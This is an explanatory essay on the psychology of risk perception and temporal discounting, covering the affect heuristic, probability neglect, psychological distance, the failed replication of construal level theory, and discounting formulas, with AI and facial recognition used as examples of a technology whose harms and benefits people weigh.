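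The table does not establish that bad news about risk is more powerful than good news about benefit, because nobody matched the paragraphs for strength. The high-risk paragraph on nuclear power mentions Chernobyl and plutonium, while the high-benefit one covers oil imports and economic growth.

This effect doesn't obviously depend on delay. If a frightening event makes people judge a technology's benefits to be lower in this way, present harms could seem to outweigh promised benefits even to people who don't discount the future.

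### Feeling or reasoning

Suppose Maria has a mildly good feeling about nuclear power, 6 out of 10. When someone asks how beneficial it is, she averages that feeling with what she knows about the benefits, which is also worth 6, and answers 6. Then she watches a news report about a leak at a nuclear waste store, and her feeling drops to 2. She has learned nothing new about how much electricity the stations produce, so her knowledge of the benefits is still worth 6. Her answer therefore falls to 4, the average of 6 and 2.

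Maria might also lower her rating from 6 to 4 by reasoning. If she takes "how beneficial" to mean the good nuclear power does minus the harm, she should lower her answer after learning of a new harm, even if her view of the electricity hasn't changed. Finucane and colleagues recognised this possibility and hoped that time pressure would help rule it out, but they accepted that neither of their studies excluded reasoning altogether.

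People may also treat a harm as evidence about the benefits. When facial recognition software matched Angela Lipps to a thief's fake ID, it also failed to identify the thief. A reader who concludes that the software is less useful than she had thought is being sensible, even if she is also angry. Finucane and colleagues tried to keep information about risk and benefit separate, but I doubt they fully succeeded. Their high-risk paragraph said that nuclear waste needs storing and guarding for thousands of years, and a reader could reasonably subtract that cost from the benefit to society.

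Efendić and colleagues call the negative relationship between perceived risk and benefit robust, but say that neither their study nor the original showed that feelings cause it. Participants may have taken "risky" to mean little more than "bad", and "beneficial" to mean "good". The researchers asked the American participants about their mood and found a somewhat stronger link between the two ratings among those who felt more pleasant. That might be because cheerful people rely more on mental shortcuts. But the researchers didn't change anyone's mood, and few participants were in a bad one.

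One way to separate these explanations is to ask Maria to estimate a specific figure, such as the share of the country's electricity that comes from nuclear power. The leak should not change her estimate if she has only been subtracting harms from benefits, but it might lower it if her feelings are affecting how she judges everything about nuclear power.

Fox-Glassman and Weber told the people rating benefits to ignore the risks and judge gross benefits. Nuclear power came ninth of the 30 items for benefit, just below fire fighting, even though it was the most dreaded item and came second for risk. That suggests people can dread a technology and still recognise its benefits, at least when asked about them clearly. But these are averages from separate groups, so they can't show whether the people who dreaded nuclear power most also saw the least benefit in it.

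I think the affect heuristic probably explains part of the effect, but that ordinary reasoning and loosely worded questions explain more of it than the heuristic's name suggests.

### When people stop attending to the odds

Telling people that a technology is very unlikely to cause an accident may not reassure them much if the accident is frightening enough. In 2002 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this probability neglect, meaning that people with strong feelings about an outcome pay too little attention to how likely it is.

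In experiments from 2001, Rottenstreich and Hsee found that when a gamble's outcome was emotionally powerful, changing its probability from 99% to 1% made relatively little difference to how attractive or unattractive the gamble seemed. Slovic and colleagues cite these experiments and think this insensitivity to probability helps explain why worries about nuclear power persist after people hear how small the chances of disaster are.

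Comparing emotional outcomes with unemotional ones is difficult, because an electric shock may simply be worse than a $20 fine. In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) dealt with this by matching each side effect of a drug with an amount of money, based on each participant's own valuation. They asked 40 students in Basel how much extra they would pay for a drug that didn't have each of 12 side effects, including fever, insomnia and memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs that each carried some chance of a side effect, and between pairs of lotteries that carried the same chances of losing the amounts they had named.

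A student choosing between two drugs might be willing to pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. One drug carries a 15% chance of fever and the other a 10% chance of insomnia. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives an expected loss of 3 francs for the fever drug and 2.50 for the insomnia drug, so by that standard the student should choose the insomnia drug. A student who ignored the probabilities and asked only which side effect was worse would choose the fever drug.

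The students chose the option with the better expected value 61% of the time when the choices involved money, but 49% of the time when they involved side effects. On average, they reversed 46% of their choices between the two versions. Some reversals may be inconsistency, since people often answer differently when they face the same choice twice. But when the researchers modelled the choices, they found that people more often compared only the outcomes when side effects were at stake. In another of their experiments, which tracked what information people looked at, participants paid less attention to the probabilities when choosing between drugs than between sums of money.

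The students rated every side effect as more upsetting than losing the sum they would pay to avoid it, so those sums may have understated how much they minded the side effects. That could make some of their choices between drugs look worse than they were, but it would not easily explain why people looked less at the probabilities. The evidence supports reduced attention to probability when feelings are strong, but not complete neglect.

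Expertise may not fully prevent feelings from influencing judgements of risk. Slovic and colleagues describe a survey in which British toxicologists gave quick good-or-bad ratings to 30 chemical items, such as benzene and aspirin. The toxicologists then judged the risk from an exposure less than a hundredth of the level at which a regulator would begin to worry, so the risks should all have been tiny. Yet 95 of the 97 toxicologists tended to see more risk in the chemicals they had rated as bad. They may have had reasons, such as doubts about the regulator's threshold for the nastier chemicals, but a hundredfold margin should have covered most of those.

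Feelings may matter less when people estimate how often something happens. In the 2012 study in Basel, deaths that people knew of among their acquaintances predicted those estimates better than dread did. A person could therefore estimate the number of accidents fairly accurately and still find the technology intolerable.

### Enthusiasm can hide risk

If one overall feeling shapes judgements of both risk and benefit, liking a technology should make it seem safer than it is. In the replication by Efendić and colleagues, people who read only about a technology's benefits lowered their estimates of its risk by 0.62 points, which fits this prediction. An investor excited by what AI might do for medicine could underrate its dangers, just as someone horrified by a wrongful arrest underrates AI's uses.

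Hope can also make people less attentive to the odds. Imagining a lottery win probably feels much the same whether the chance is one in 10,000 or one in 10 million. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz found that emotional and monetary choices also differed for pleasant outcomes, such as hotel amenities like a sea view, although the tendency to ignore probabilities was clearest for unpleasant ones.

Financial analysts seem to let their overall feelings about an unfamiliar stock shape their judgements of both its risk and its return. According to Slovic and colleagues, a 2001 study by Ganzach found that analysts expected high returns and low risk from unfamiliar stocks they thought good, and low returns and high risk from those they thought bad. For familiar stocks, they expected higher returns to come with higher risk, as finance textbooks teach. If technologies are like stocks in this respect,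 overall feelings should influence these judgements most when a technology is new, and less once people know it well enough to judge its risks and benefits separately.

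## Why can a vivid harm seem closer in time?

Strong feelings about an event may also make it seem nearer. Two people may both know that their dentist appointment is eight weeks away, but the one who dreads it may feel that it is very soon. Researchers measure how near an event feels, or its psychological distance, by asking people to rate it, for example from 1 ("feels very close") to 10 ("feels very distant").

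Psychologists often failed to separate how far away an event is from how far away it feels. In a typical experiment, they asked some people to think about an event tomorrow and others to think about the same event next year, then attributed any difference in their answers to psychological distance. This can't show whether a harm feels nearer than its date warrants, because the date changed as well. A better experiment would keep the date fixed and change how people feel.

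### Emotional and neutral descriptions

*Feeling Close* (Van Boven, Kane and colleagues, 2010) reports six experiments with 295 people in total. In the first, 40 students at the University of Colorado thought of an embarrassing moment since starting university. Some then described it as though they were living through it again, while the others wrote a detached account of the facts. On a 10-point scale of how distant the moment felt, the students who relived it averaged 4.90 and those who wrote the detached account averaged 6.66.

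The table shows the results of all four experiments that compared emotional and neutral descriptions. Higher numbers mean the event felt further away. The scale ran to 10 in the first experiment and to 9 in the others.

| Event | Described emotionally | Described neutrally |
|---|---|---|
| Embarrassing moment | 4.90 | 6.66 |
| Last dentist visit | 5.11 | 6.39 |
| Next dentist visit | 4.86 | 5.84 |
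| Future event the person looked forward to | 5.47 | 6.73 |
| Future event the person dreaded | 3.87 | 5.11 |
| Virginia Tech shootings, four days earlier | 3.44 | 4.69 |

The findings about future dentist visits are the most relevant to judgements of technology, because people worry about harms that have not happened yet and so have no memory of them to relive. The emotional and neutral writers gave similar answers when first asked how many days away their next visit was, but the emotional writers felt it was closer. With only about 16 students in each group, a gap of one point could easily be due to chance, and the result was statistically clear only when Van Boven and colleagues combined past and future visits.

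Emotional writing made welcome events feel closer by about as much as it did dreaded ones, which suggests that a moving story could make a promised cure feel closer by as much as it would a harm. But dreaded events that students described neutrally still felt slightly closer than welcome events that other students described with emotion. Van Boven and colleagues suggest this is because bad events arouse stronger feelings. Alternatively, the dreaded events may actually have been due sooner, since the students chose their own.

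In the writing task, the neutral writers were told to describe the event so that they felt nothing at all, and no group wrote without instructions. The detached accounts may therefore have made events seem more distant, while the emotional ones had little effect. People who have just tried to relive an event may also guess that the researcher expects them to say it feels close.

Another experiment avoided both problems by giving people something to be nervous about. Fifty students were told that in 15 minutes some of them would dance alone to Devo's "Whip It" while the rest watched, though nobody actually had to dance. Those expecting to dance rated the performance as closer than those expecting to watch did (3.64 against 4.88 on a 10-point scale), but the two groups' estimates of how many minutes remained did not differ. So an event can feel closer to people even when they don't think it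 will happen sooner.

The researchers then tested whether people were using their nerves as a sign of closeness. They told another 24 students that they would soon dance in front of a camera, and played them whale songs while they waited. They told some students that the songs did not affect mental performance. In this group, the stronger the students' feelings were, the closer the dance seemed, with a correlation of −0.82 between emotion and distance. They told others that the songs were eerie and might cause anxiety and fear. In that group the correlation was 0.43, which is not clearly different from zero in so small a group. Students who could attribute their nerves to the songs apparently did not treat those nerves as evidence that the dance was near.

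None of these experiments varied how detailed or vivid an event was. In a follow-up with 60 students, those who wrote emotionally did not report thinking more about the specific details of the event. They did report slightly stronger emotions (1.68 against 1.32 on a scale from 1 to 5). Events that came to mind easily also felt closer, but writing emotionally didn't make events significantly easier to recall. If emotion is what makes an event seem closer, the details of Angela Lipps's story will make wrongful arrests seem closer only to readers who are upset by them.

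### Every day or every year

Newspapers can describe the same continuing danger by the day or by the year. Chandran and Menon (2004), in *When a Day Means More than a Year*, suspected that a danger feels closer, and therefore bigger, when people read that it strikes "every day".

In one of their studies, 64 students read an article claiming that mobile phones expose people's heads to harmful radiation and could cause brain cancer. Some read that "a significant number" of users were at risk every day, and others read that this was true every year. Readers of the daily version put their own risk at 68 out of 100 on average, and readers of the yearly version put it at 26. In a similar study of glandular fever with 46 students, the figures were 22 and 5.

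Chandran and Menon tested whether closeness was responsible by giving 153 students an article about heart disease and asking how soon the danger seemed. On a seven-point scale from now to later, the danger scored 4.22 with daily wording and 5.03 with yearly wording. The students also found the daily version easier to picture. When the article said that people *succumb* to heart disease every day, readers judged their own risk to be higher than when it said every year (56 against 42). When it said that people *avert* heart disease, readers judged their risk to be lower with the daily version (34 against 42). Chandran and Menon took this reversal as support for their theory, reasoning that daily wording makes safety seem closer just as it makes danger seem closer.

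A simpler explanation is that the students may just have been making a sensible guess about a missing number. "A significant number" of victims every day adds up to far more than "a significant number" every year. When the researchers asked students what they had taken the phrase to mean, those who read the daily version inferred that a larger share of people was at risk. The reversal fits this explanation equally well, because the more people avert a disease, the safer everyone is. Chandran and Menon report that two further studies with equivalent numbers in both versions gave the same result, but they don't give the figures.

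Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to make a risk seem riskier*, gave participants the death tolls and found the opposite. They asked 48 students in Sydney to rate 11 causes of death on a scale from 0 to 25 in two sessions a week apart. Students read, for example, that cancer kills 100 people in Australia every day in one session and 36,500 every year in the other, with the order varying between students. The yearly figures produced higher ratings for all 11 causes, averaging 14.53 against 13.23 for the daily figures. The gap was largest for road accidents, which scored 16.38 when described as killing 2,200 people a year and 13.13 when described as killing six a day.

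Bonner and Newell attribute this to the ratio bias, a tendency to respond to the number of cases and neglect the total they come from. In a 1997 study by Yamagishi, people rated cancer as riskier when it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is almost twice as high. In the same way, 36,500 deaths a year sound worse than 100 a day, and people don't adjust enough for the longer period.

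However, 18 of the 48 students gave higher ratings to the daily figures, and more of them did so consistently across the 11 causes than would be expected by chance. Perhaps daily wording makes a danger feel closer to some people, but the size of the yearly number usually outweighs that effect. We can't tell from this experiment, because Bonner and Newell did not ask how close anything felt. They also asked about the risk to an average Australian, whereas Chandran and Menon's largest effects concerned people's own risk. In the glandular fever study, changing the wording raised the estimate for the average student only from 21 to 26.

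If both results hold, a report on wrongful arrests would worry readers more by saying they happen "every day" than "every year", unless it includes a count. In that case, the yearly total would usually worry readers more than the daily one, and a total for the decade might worry them even more.

### Years left or a date

Forecasts about technology usually give a time, either as a date or as a number of years from now. *Temporal Frames of Environmental Threats* (Tetik and Faro, 2025) compared the two by telling about 400 people that, at current rates of deforestation, the Amazon rainforest would become a savannah either "by 2064" or "in 41 years", which meant the same thing at the time. On a scale from 1 (very short) to 7 (very long), people who read the number of years rated the wait as slightly shorter than those who read the date (2.17 versus 2.46).

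The wording also affected what people did. In a trial with 23,035 users, a news app sent an alert saying that drought would displace 700 million people, either "by 2030" or "in 7 years". Of those who saw the number of years, 2.5% opened the article, compared with 1.9% of those who saw the date. In another study, people chose between charities for two endangered species, and 54% picked the charity for Andean bears when they read how many years the bears had left, compared with 41% when they read the date of extinction. Closeness may not fully explain these results, because readers who see a date also have to work out how many years away it is.

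For good news, the effect seems to vanish or reverse. Earlier research found that people expecting money feel the wait is longer when they read the number of months than when they read the date. Tetik and Faro asked 201 people to imagine paying or receiving $3,500 in five months, or in October. Of those who would pay, 62% said "in 5 months" felt shorter. Of those who would receive the money, 58% said it felt longer, but that group had only around 100 people, so 58% is not clearly more than half. If the pattern applies to AI, a promise to cure Alzheimer's "in ten years" could feel more remote than a promise with a date, and a warning of catastrophe "in ten years" could feel nearer.

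Whether the event was good or bad made far more difference than the wording. Tetik and Faro told 800 people that in 40 years Andean bears would either be facing extinction or have a healthy population. People rated the time until then as shorter for extinction (2.36) than for a healthy population (4.27). That gap is almost two points, whereas the wording made a difference of half a point or less. This is some of the best evidence that a bad outcome can feel nearer than a good one with the same date. Still, people who call 40 years "very short" may mean that it leaves too little time to save the bears, a concern that a healthy population doesn't raise. They would then be judging the task rather than how near the date feels.

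### The theory that linked distance to detail

For many years, construal level theory seemed to explain why near events feel more important than distant ones. It holds that people think about near events concretely and distant ones abstractly. A year before a wedding, a guest will think of two people celebrating their love, but the day before, the same guest will be thinking about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. The theory also applies to three other kinds of distance: places far away, people unlike oneself, and events that probably won't happen.

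Under the theory, a cure fifteen years away would be an abstraction such as "the end of dementia", with no patients or hospital wards in the picture, and so would arouse little feeling. The theory's supporters also reported the reverse effect, that people judge an event to be closer when they think about it concretely. Detail alone would then make a harm in a news story feel near. Chandran and Menon used the theory to argue that the phrase "every day" makes a danger feel near and therefore concrete, and that a concrete danger is more threatening.

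In one of the theory's founding experiments, which Liberman and Trope published in 1998, 32 participants imagined doing 19 things, such as locking a door, either tomorrow or next year. For each, they chose between a concrete description ("putting a key in the lock") and an abstract one ("securing the house"). Those who imagined next year chose the abstract one more often. The two groups' averages were 0.92 standard deviations apart (the effect size, d), which is large for this kind of research.

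In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 2,941 people. This was part of a project in which 78 laboratories tested 11,775 people across 27 countries and regions. Other participants did similar experiments on the remaining kinds of distance. A positive d means people thought more abstractly about the more distant event, as the theory predicts.

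| Kind of distance | Near and far versions | d in the original study | d in the new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow, next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Place | A flat nearby, a flat in a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | A friend with a 95% or 5% chance of moving house | No direct original | 0.03 |
| Social | A person similar or dissimilar to oneself | No direct original | −0.27 |

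People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for people who imagined tomorrow. A study would need nearly 5,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, and the median study in this field had 70. The negative result for social distance disappeared once Calderon and colleagues accounted for how flattering the descriptions were. The abstract ones were more flattering, and people describe someone like themselves more kindly.

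The theory had looked much stronger in 2015, when a review of the published experiments found a medium-sized effect. A later reanalysis of the same experiments corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results and put the direct effect of distance on abstraction near zero. In a broader check described in *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), researchers repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with two and a half times as many participants, 6,513 in all, and 19 of the studies failed to replicate.

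Defenders of the theory dispute the multi-laboratory result. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* (2026) objects that many participants were inattentive or not tested in their native language, that some translations lost the original meaning, and that some cues for distance were weak or confusing. It also reports a reanalysis and a new experiment that do find an effect of time. A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories* (2026), raises further problems with design and measurement, and argues for revising the theory as evidence comes in rather than declaring it a success or a failure.

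Inattention was common in the experiment on time, where 21.5% of participants could not say afterwards which time they had imagined. But excluding them left the estimate at 0.08, and results did not vary detectably between countries or languages. The single questionnaire is a more serious limitation, because it captures only one part of what the theory means by abstraction. Time probably does have some effect on how abstractly people think. An earlier large experiment, *Does Temporal Distance Influence Abstraction?*, also found an effect in the predicted direction that was much smaller than the original. An effect that small could hardly explain why people are unmoved by a cure fifteen years away.

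### Feeling close without the theory

The multi-laboratory study varied how far away an event was and measured how abstractly people thought about it. It didn't test whether an upsetting event feels closer, or whether a closer event seems more dangerous. Its participants could sense distance, since they rated next year as clearly further off than tomorrow. Van Boven and colleagues had argued from the start that emotion works independently of abstraction, so their results can hold even if the theory is wrong. Chandran and Menon's explanation is weakened more, because it assumes that nearness makes a danger concrete, and their readers' guesses about the missing number can explain the ratings instead.

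The experiments on emotion were small, with between 24 and 84 participants each, all recruited on one campus. That is about as small as the studies that have since failed to replicate. It is also a little surprising that all six found an effect, because experiments that small should miss a moderate effect fairly often. Tetik and Faro used larger samples, and their results make it more believable that felt distance can change while the date stays the same, but they compared wordings and outcomes, not calm and upset readers.

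There is even less evidence about technology. The only example here is the article on mobile phones, and the students who read it rated their risk but did not say how close the danger felt or what they thought of phones overall. Their ratings therefore don't show whether a harm that feels nearer turns people against the technology that causes it.

Unlike a dentist visit, most harms from technology also have no set date. When a reader of the Lipps story says that the next wrongful arrest feels close, she may mean that she expects one soon, that she thinks one is likely, or that it could happen to someone like her. The first two are beliefs that a record of arrests could prove wrong. To find out whether the feeling of closeness adds anything to them, researchers would have to ask readers when they expect the next wrongful arrest, how likely they think it is, and how close it feels. They would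 then have to check whether the feeling still predicts views of facial recognition among readers who gave the same date and probability.

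## How much does delay shrink a promised benefit?

People may value a cure less because they have to wait for it, even if they know when it is due and that date feels neither near nor far. Economists and psychologists describe this temporal discounting with formulas that turn a delay into a weight, where 1 means the outcome counts in full and 0.5 means it counts half.

### Three formulas

Paul Samuelson's standard formula from 1937 is, in its simplest form:

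V = A / (1 + r)^t

A is the outcome's value when it arrives, t is the number of years until then, and V is its value today. The discount rate, r, sets how fast the value falls with delay. At a rate of 0.05, or 5% a year, a benefit of 100 is worth about 95 today if it is one year away and about 48 if it is fifteen years away. Samuelson discounted a person's well-being in each period in this way and added up the results.

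Under exponential discounting, the weight a person gives an outcome falls by the same proportion with each year of delay. If two outcomes are delayed further by the same amount, the person's preference between them stays the same.

Real preferences often change. Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, describes the psychologist George Ainslie's finding that many people would take $50 now over $100 in six months, but would not take $50 in three months over $100 in nine. The extra wait is six months in both cases. A hyperbolic formula can produce both choices:

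V = A / (1 + kt)

Here k measures how steeply a person discounts, and a k of zero means the future counts as much as the present. With a k of 3, the $100 in six months is worth $40 today, so the person prefers the $50. If both payments are delayed by another three months, the $50 is worth $28.57 and the $100 is worth $30.77, so the person prefers the $100. Ainslie's 1975 curve used a weight of 1/t. Richard Herrnstein and James Mazur later suggested the version with k, which most researchers now use.

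In 1997 the economist David Laibson used a simpler formula with a similar effect, known as quasi-hyperbolic discounting. An immediate outcome counts in full. For anything later:

V = β × δ^t × A

The yearly factor δ (delta) is a little below 1 and works like Samuelson's discount rate. The other factor, β (beta), also between 0 and 1, is a penalty applied once to any benefit that isn't immediate. If β is 1, the penalty disappears and the discounting is exponential.

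The table shows the weight each formula gives to an outcome, using illustrative values. For the quasi-hyperbolic formula, β is 0.6 and δ is 0.952, which matches a discount rate of 5%.

| Formula | Now | In 5 years | In 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, r = 0.05 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

Bringing a cure forward from fifteen years away to five would raise its value under all three formulas. Its value to the hyperbolic discounter would roughly double, but would still be less than half that of a cure available today.

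### What people want in return for waiting

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much they would need later to make up for not receiving $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. Frederick and colleagues calculate that these answers imply average yearly discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%.

The ten-year average includes the steep first month, so it overstates how much people discounted the later years. The discount rate was 345% for the first month, 100% for the rest of the first year, and only 7.7% for the next nine years. On these figures, a promised benefit loses much of its value once it is delayed at all, and adding a few years to an already long delay makes less difference.

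But it isn't clear that the rate keeps falling. When Frederick and colleagues compared estimates from many studies, they found lower rates in studies with longer delays, but the relationship vanished once they left out studies with delays of a year or less. This fits Laibson's formula, which treats only the present as special, better than it fits a hyperbola.

Daniel Read offered another explanation in 2001, that people discount more when they consider a period in parts. He measured discounting over two years and over the three eight-month periods within them. The short periods added up to more discounting than the single long one, but the rate was about the same across the three. People may therefore seem less impatient over long periods only because they considered the whole period at once.

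People also discount small sums more steeply than large ones. Thaler's participants were on average indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, which implies an annual discount rate of 139%. For $3,000 now, they wanted $4,000 in a year, a rate of 29%. A cure for Alzheimer's is worth far more than $3,000, so rates from small sums probably exaggerate how much people would discount it.

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, tested 13,629 people in 61 countries. Each participant first chose between receiving about 10% of their country's average monthly household income now and receiving 10% more in a year. For Americans, the choice was $500 now or $550 in a year. If they took the $500, the later sum rose to $600 and then $750. If they chose to wait, it fell to $510 and then $505. Participants also answered similar questions about payments they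 would have to make and about larger sums.

The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0, for someone who always waited for gains and paid early, to 19, for someone who always took gains at once and paid late. The average was 10.3. National averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, but at most 20% of the variation in scores was between countries rather than between people in the same country.

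People discounted more in countries with lower incomes, more inequality or very high inflation. Taking money now is sensible if it will soon buy much less, so some apparent impatience is probably a reaction to circumstances. But inflation can't explain everything, because people in countries with hyperinflation discounted gains extremely steeply and did not do the same with payments, even though delaying a payment for a year would have made it much cheaper in real terms.

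All the choices were hypothetical. Ruggeri and colleagues cite earlier research in which hypothetical and real choices were very similar, but that research was also about money.

### Losses shrink less than gains

Thaler also asked people to imagine a traffic fine they could pay now or later. They discounted the fine at much lower rates than money they expected to receive. People usually discount delayed gains more steeply than delayed losses, a pattern called the sign effect.

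In *Discounting Future Green*, Hardisty and Weber (2009) tested whether the sign effect also holds for health and the environment. In one of their three studies, they recruited people from the ten American zip codes with the worst air and analysed the answers of 118 of them. Participants said what outcome in a year would be as good, or as bad, as one that began immediately. The table gives the average answers, with air quality in points on the official US index and health in weeks of better or worse health.

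| Outcome | Now | Equivalent in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving money | $250 | $395 |
| Losing money | $250 | $267.50 |
| Better air | 40 points | 58 points |
| Worse air | 40 points | 45.2 points |
| Better health | 12 weeks | 21.2 weeks |
| Worse health | 12 weeks | 11.9 weeks |

Delay made gains much less attractive but losses only slightly less unpleasant, and it did not make illness seem any less bad. The gap between gains and losses was widest for health. Hardisty and Weber suggest that this is because descriptions of illness and recovery arouse stronger feelings than descriptions of money. This matters for AI because many of its promised benefits are medical, and a person may strongly discount a treatment due next year without discounting an illness due next year at all.

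Their other two studies, with 65 and 146 people, also found a large sign effect, and in all three people discounted money and air quality at similar rates. (*Why Chinese Discount Future Financial and Environmental Gains but not Losses*, by Gong, Krantz and Weber, also found the sign effect, but its participants discounted the benefits of using the environment more than money.) People who steeply discounted one kind of gain tended to steeply discount others. In the first study, for example, the correlation between discount rates for gaining money and for cleaner air was 0.68. The correlation between discount rates for gaining and losing money was −0.20, which in a sample of 65 is not clearly different from zero. Knowing that someone is impatient for a cure is therefore almost no help in predicting whether they neglect future dangers.

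The sign effect is common but far from universal. In the 61-country study, 40.1% of participants showed it, choosing a smaller gain now over a larger one later but also choosing to pay a smaller sum now over a larger one later. It was the most common departure from the standard formula in 49 of the countries. The test offered only a few sums, so it could have missed people whose discount rates for gains and losses differed only slightly.

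One likely reason for the sign effect is that waiting for something bad is unpleasant. In 1987, George Loewenstein asked people how much they would pay to avoid an electric shock at various times, and on average they would pay more to avoid a later shock than an immediate one. If they had only discounted the future, they would have paid less to avoid the later shock. In *Feelings of dread and intertemporal choice* (Harris, 2012), people also preferred misfortunes such as losing an irreplaceable photo to happen now rather than later. *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2013) describes the same preference for having pain sooner, which implies that anticipating pain is unpleasant. Researchers call this unpleasantness dread, but it is different from dread risk, which is a quality of certain dangers rather than of waiting.

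According to *Temporal Discounting of Losses*, pleasant anticipation, which should make people happy to wait for good things, is weaker than dread. If so, looking forward to a cure adds a little to its value, but less than fearing an illness adds to its badness.

People put off some unpleasant things rather than hurrying to get them over with. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin imagine someone choosing in February between seven hours of work on a tax return on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They suggest that most people would choose the seven hours, but would want to put the work off when April came. Unlike a shock, which is frightening and over quickly, a tax return is merely tedious, so people may not dread it.

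People can't get an AI catastrophe over with, and if it came sooner, they would lose the good years before it. Dread could still make a possible catastrophe matter more today, but only to people who think about it.

### A harm now and a cure in fifteen years

An example shows how much these rates matter. Suppose a technology does 10 units of harm now and will bring 30 units of benefit in fifteen years. Suppose it may also cause a catastrophe in fifteen years, which counts as 30 units of harm after adjusting for its probability.

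| Outcome | Size | How the person discounts it | Weight today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present harm | 10 | Not at all | 10 |
| Benefit in 15 years | 30 | Exponential, r = 0.05 | 14.4 |
| Benefit in 15 years | 30 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 | 6.3 |
| Catastrophe in 15 years | 30 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 12 |

Someone who discounts exponentially at 5% thinks the benefit is worth the harm, while someone who discounts hyperbolically with a k of 0.25 does not, even though they agree on the size and timing of both.

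These values of k are invented but not extreme. In the first two studies by Hardisty and Weber, the average k for gains a year away ranged from 0.35 to 0.77, so 0.25 implies more patience than their participants showed on average. In their third study, people thought 28 days of worse air starting now was as bad as 58 days starting in ten years, which gives a k of about 0.11. The lower figure for the catastrophe reflects the sign effect.

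The benefit falls below the harm because the discount curve is steep, not because it is hyperbolic. Exponential discounting at about 11% would also reduce the benefit to 6.3, and any rate above 7.6% would bring it below 10. Governments and voters could disagree about a technology because their discount rates differ by a few percentage points.

The shape of the discount curve affects how preferences change as the harm and benefit get closer. Suppose the harm will start in ten years and the benefit will come fifteen years after that. With a k of 0.25, the harm weighs 2.9 and the benefit 4.1, so the person favours the technology. The preference reverses when the harm is about three and a half years away, which couldn't happen under exponential discounting. A person could therefore support a technology while its effects are distant and turn against it as the harm approaches, without learning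 anything new about it.

The catastrophe is as large as the benefit and just as far away, yet it still weighs 12, more than the present harm. So discounting alone doesn't necessarily make present harms outweigh future catastrophes. Ann, the imaginary person in the first section, gave all future outcomes a third of the weight of present ones, which may be unusual. If she had resembled the people in these studies, she would have discounted the cure more than the catastrophe.

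If the person discounted the catastrophe with the same k as the benefit, it would also weigh 6.3. Even with a k of 0.1, it would weigh less than the present harm if it were more than twenty years away.

Feelings may also count for less when an outcome is distant. Chang and Pham, in *Affect as a Decision-Making System of the Present*, report five experiments with more than 630 students. In one, students chose between a more emotionally appealing apartment and a more practical one. They were more likely to choose the appealing one if they would be moving within the next month than if the move was over a year away. If the same is true of dangers, a person could find an arrest now and a catastrophe years away equally upsetting but let the arrest influence their judgement more. That would work against the sign effect, and none of these studies shows which is stronger for a danger fifteen years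 away.

### When the harm is the slow part

If a technology's benefits come first and its harms come later, discounting makes people too welcoming of it, at least by the standard of someone who gives both equal weight. Discounting therefore doesn't make people hostile to technology in general.

Losses may shrink more slowly than gains, but they also become small if they are far enough away. A familiar example is a smoker who gets 10 units of pleasure now and will suffer 30 units of illness in thirty years. Even with the low k of 0.1 used for the catastrophe, the illness counts for only 7.5 units now, less than the pleasure, so the smoker keeps smoking.

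A hyperbolic curve could also explain why people plan to quit smoking on Monday and then light a cigarette when Monday comes. The prospect of illness outweighs the pleasure of a cigarette that is days away, but not of one they can smoke now. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* reports that people with higher hyperbolic discount rates are more likely to behave in many unhealthy ways. That doesn't prove that discounting causes the behavior. Some smokers may doubt that they will live to enjoy a healthy old age, or smoking may change how people make these choices.

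Climate change is similar, because people get the benefit of burning fuel at once and much of the harm comes decades later. The psychologist Elke Weber argued in 2006 that people feared global warming too little because its dangers seemed distant and abstract. Columbia Business School's *50 shades green* (2015) reported her view that economists' standard discounting formula leaves out human nature, an omission that could have large consequences for climate policy.

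A 2023 review by van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute found that most people already see climate change as happening now and close to home, which suggests that researchers had overestimated how distant it feels. A sense of distance is therefore a weaker explanation for slow progress on emissions than it seemed in 2006.

Discounting could still matter, since a person can feel that a problem is near and give little weight to what it will do in 2060. But another explanation is that a driver who gives up her car bears the whole burden herself, while everyone in the world shares the benefit, so she might keep driving even if the harm came tomorrow.

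In general, the order of a technology's harms and benefits matters more than whether people are impatient. An impatient public would object to a power station whose benefits would take fifteen years to outweigh the disruption of building it, but would happily buy a gadget that does damage fifteen years after it becomes useful.

### Doubt that looks like impatience

A perfectly patient person may also prefer a small benefit now to a large one later, because the later one might never arrive. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) gives the example of a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may eat them first. The longer the bird has to wait, the less the berries should count in its decision.

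If the crows are equally likely to arrive each day, their threat has the same effect as a constant discount rate. The same is true of human promises. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that work on the cure fails for good. The chance that it survives fifteen years is 0.95^15, or 46%, so a benefit of 30 should count as 13.9. This is close to the 14.4 it was worth to someone who was sure it would arrive but discounted it at 5% a year for delay alone. Nobody could tell from their verdicts which person was doubtful and which was impatient. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* similarly points out that lenders should charge more interest when a borrower is more likely to default.

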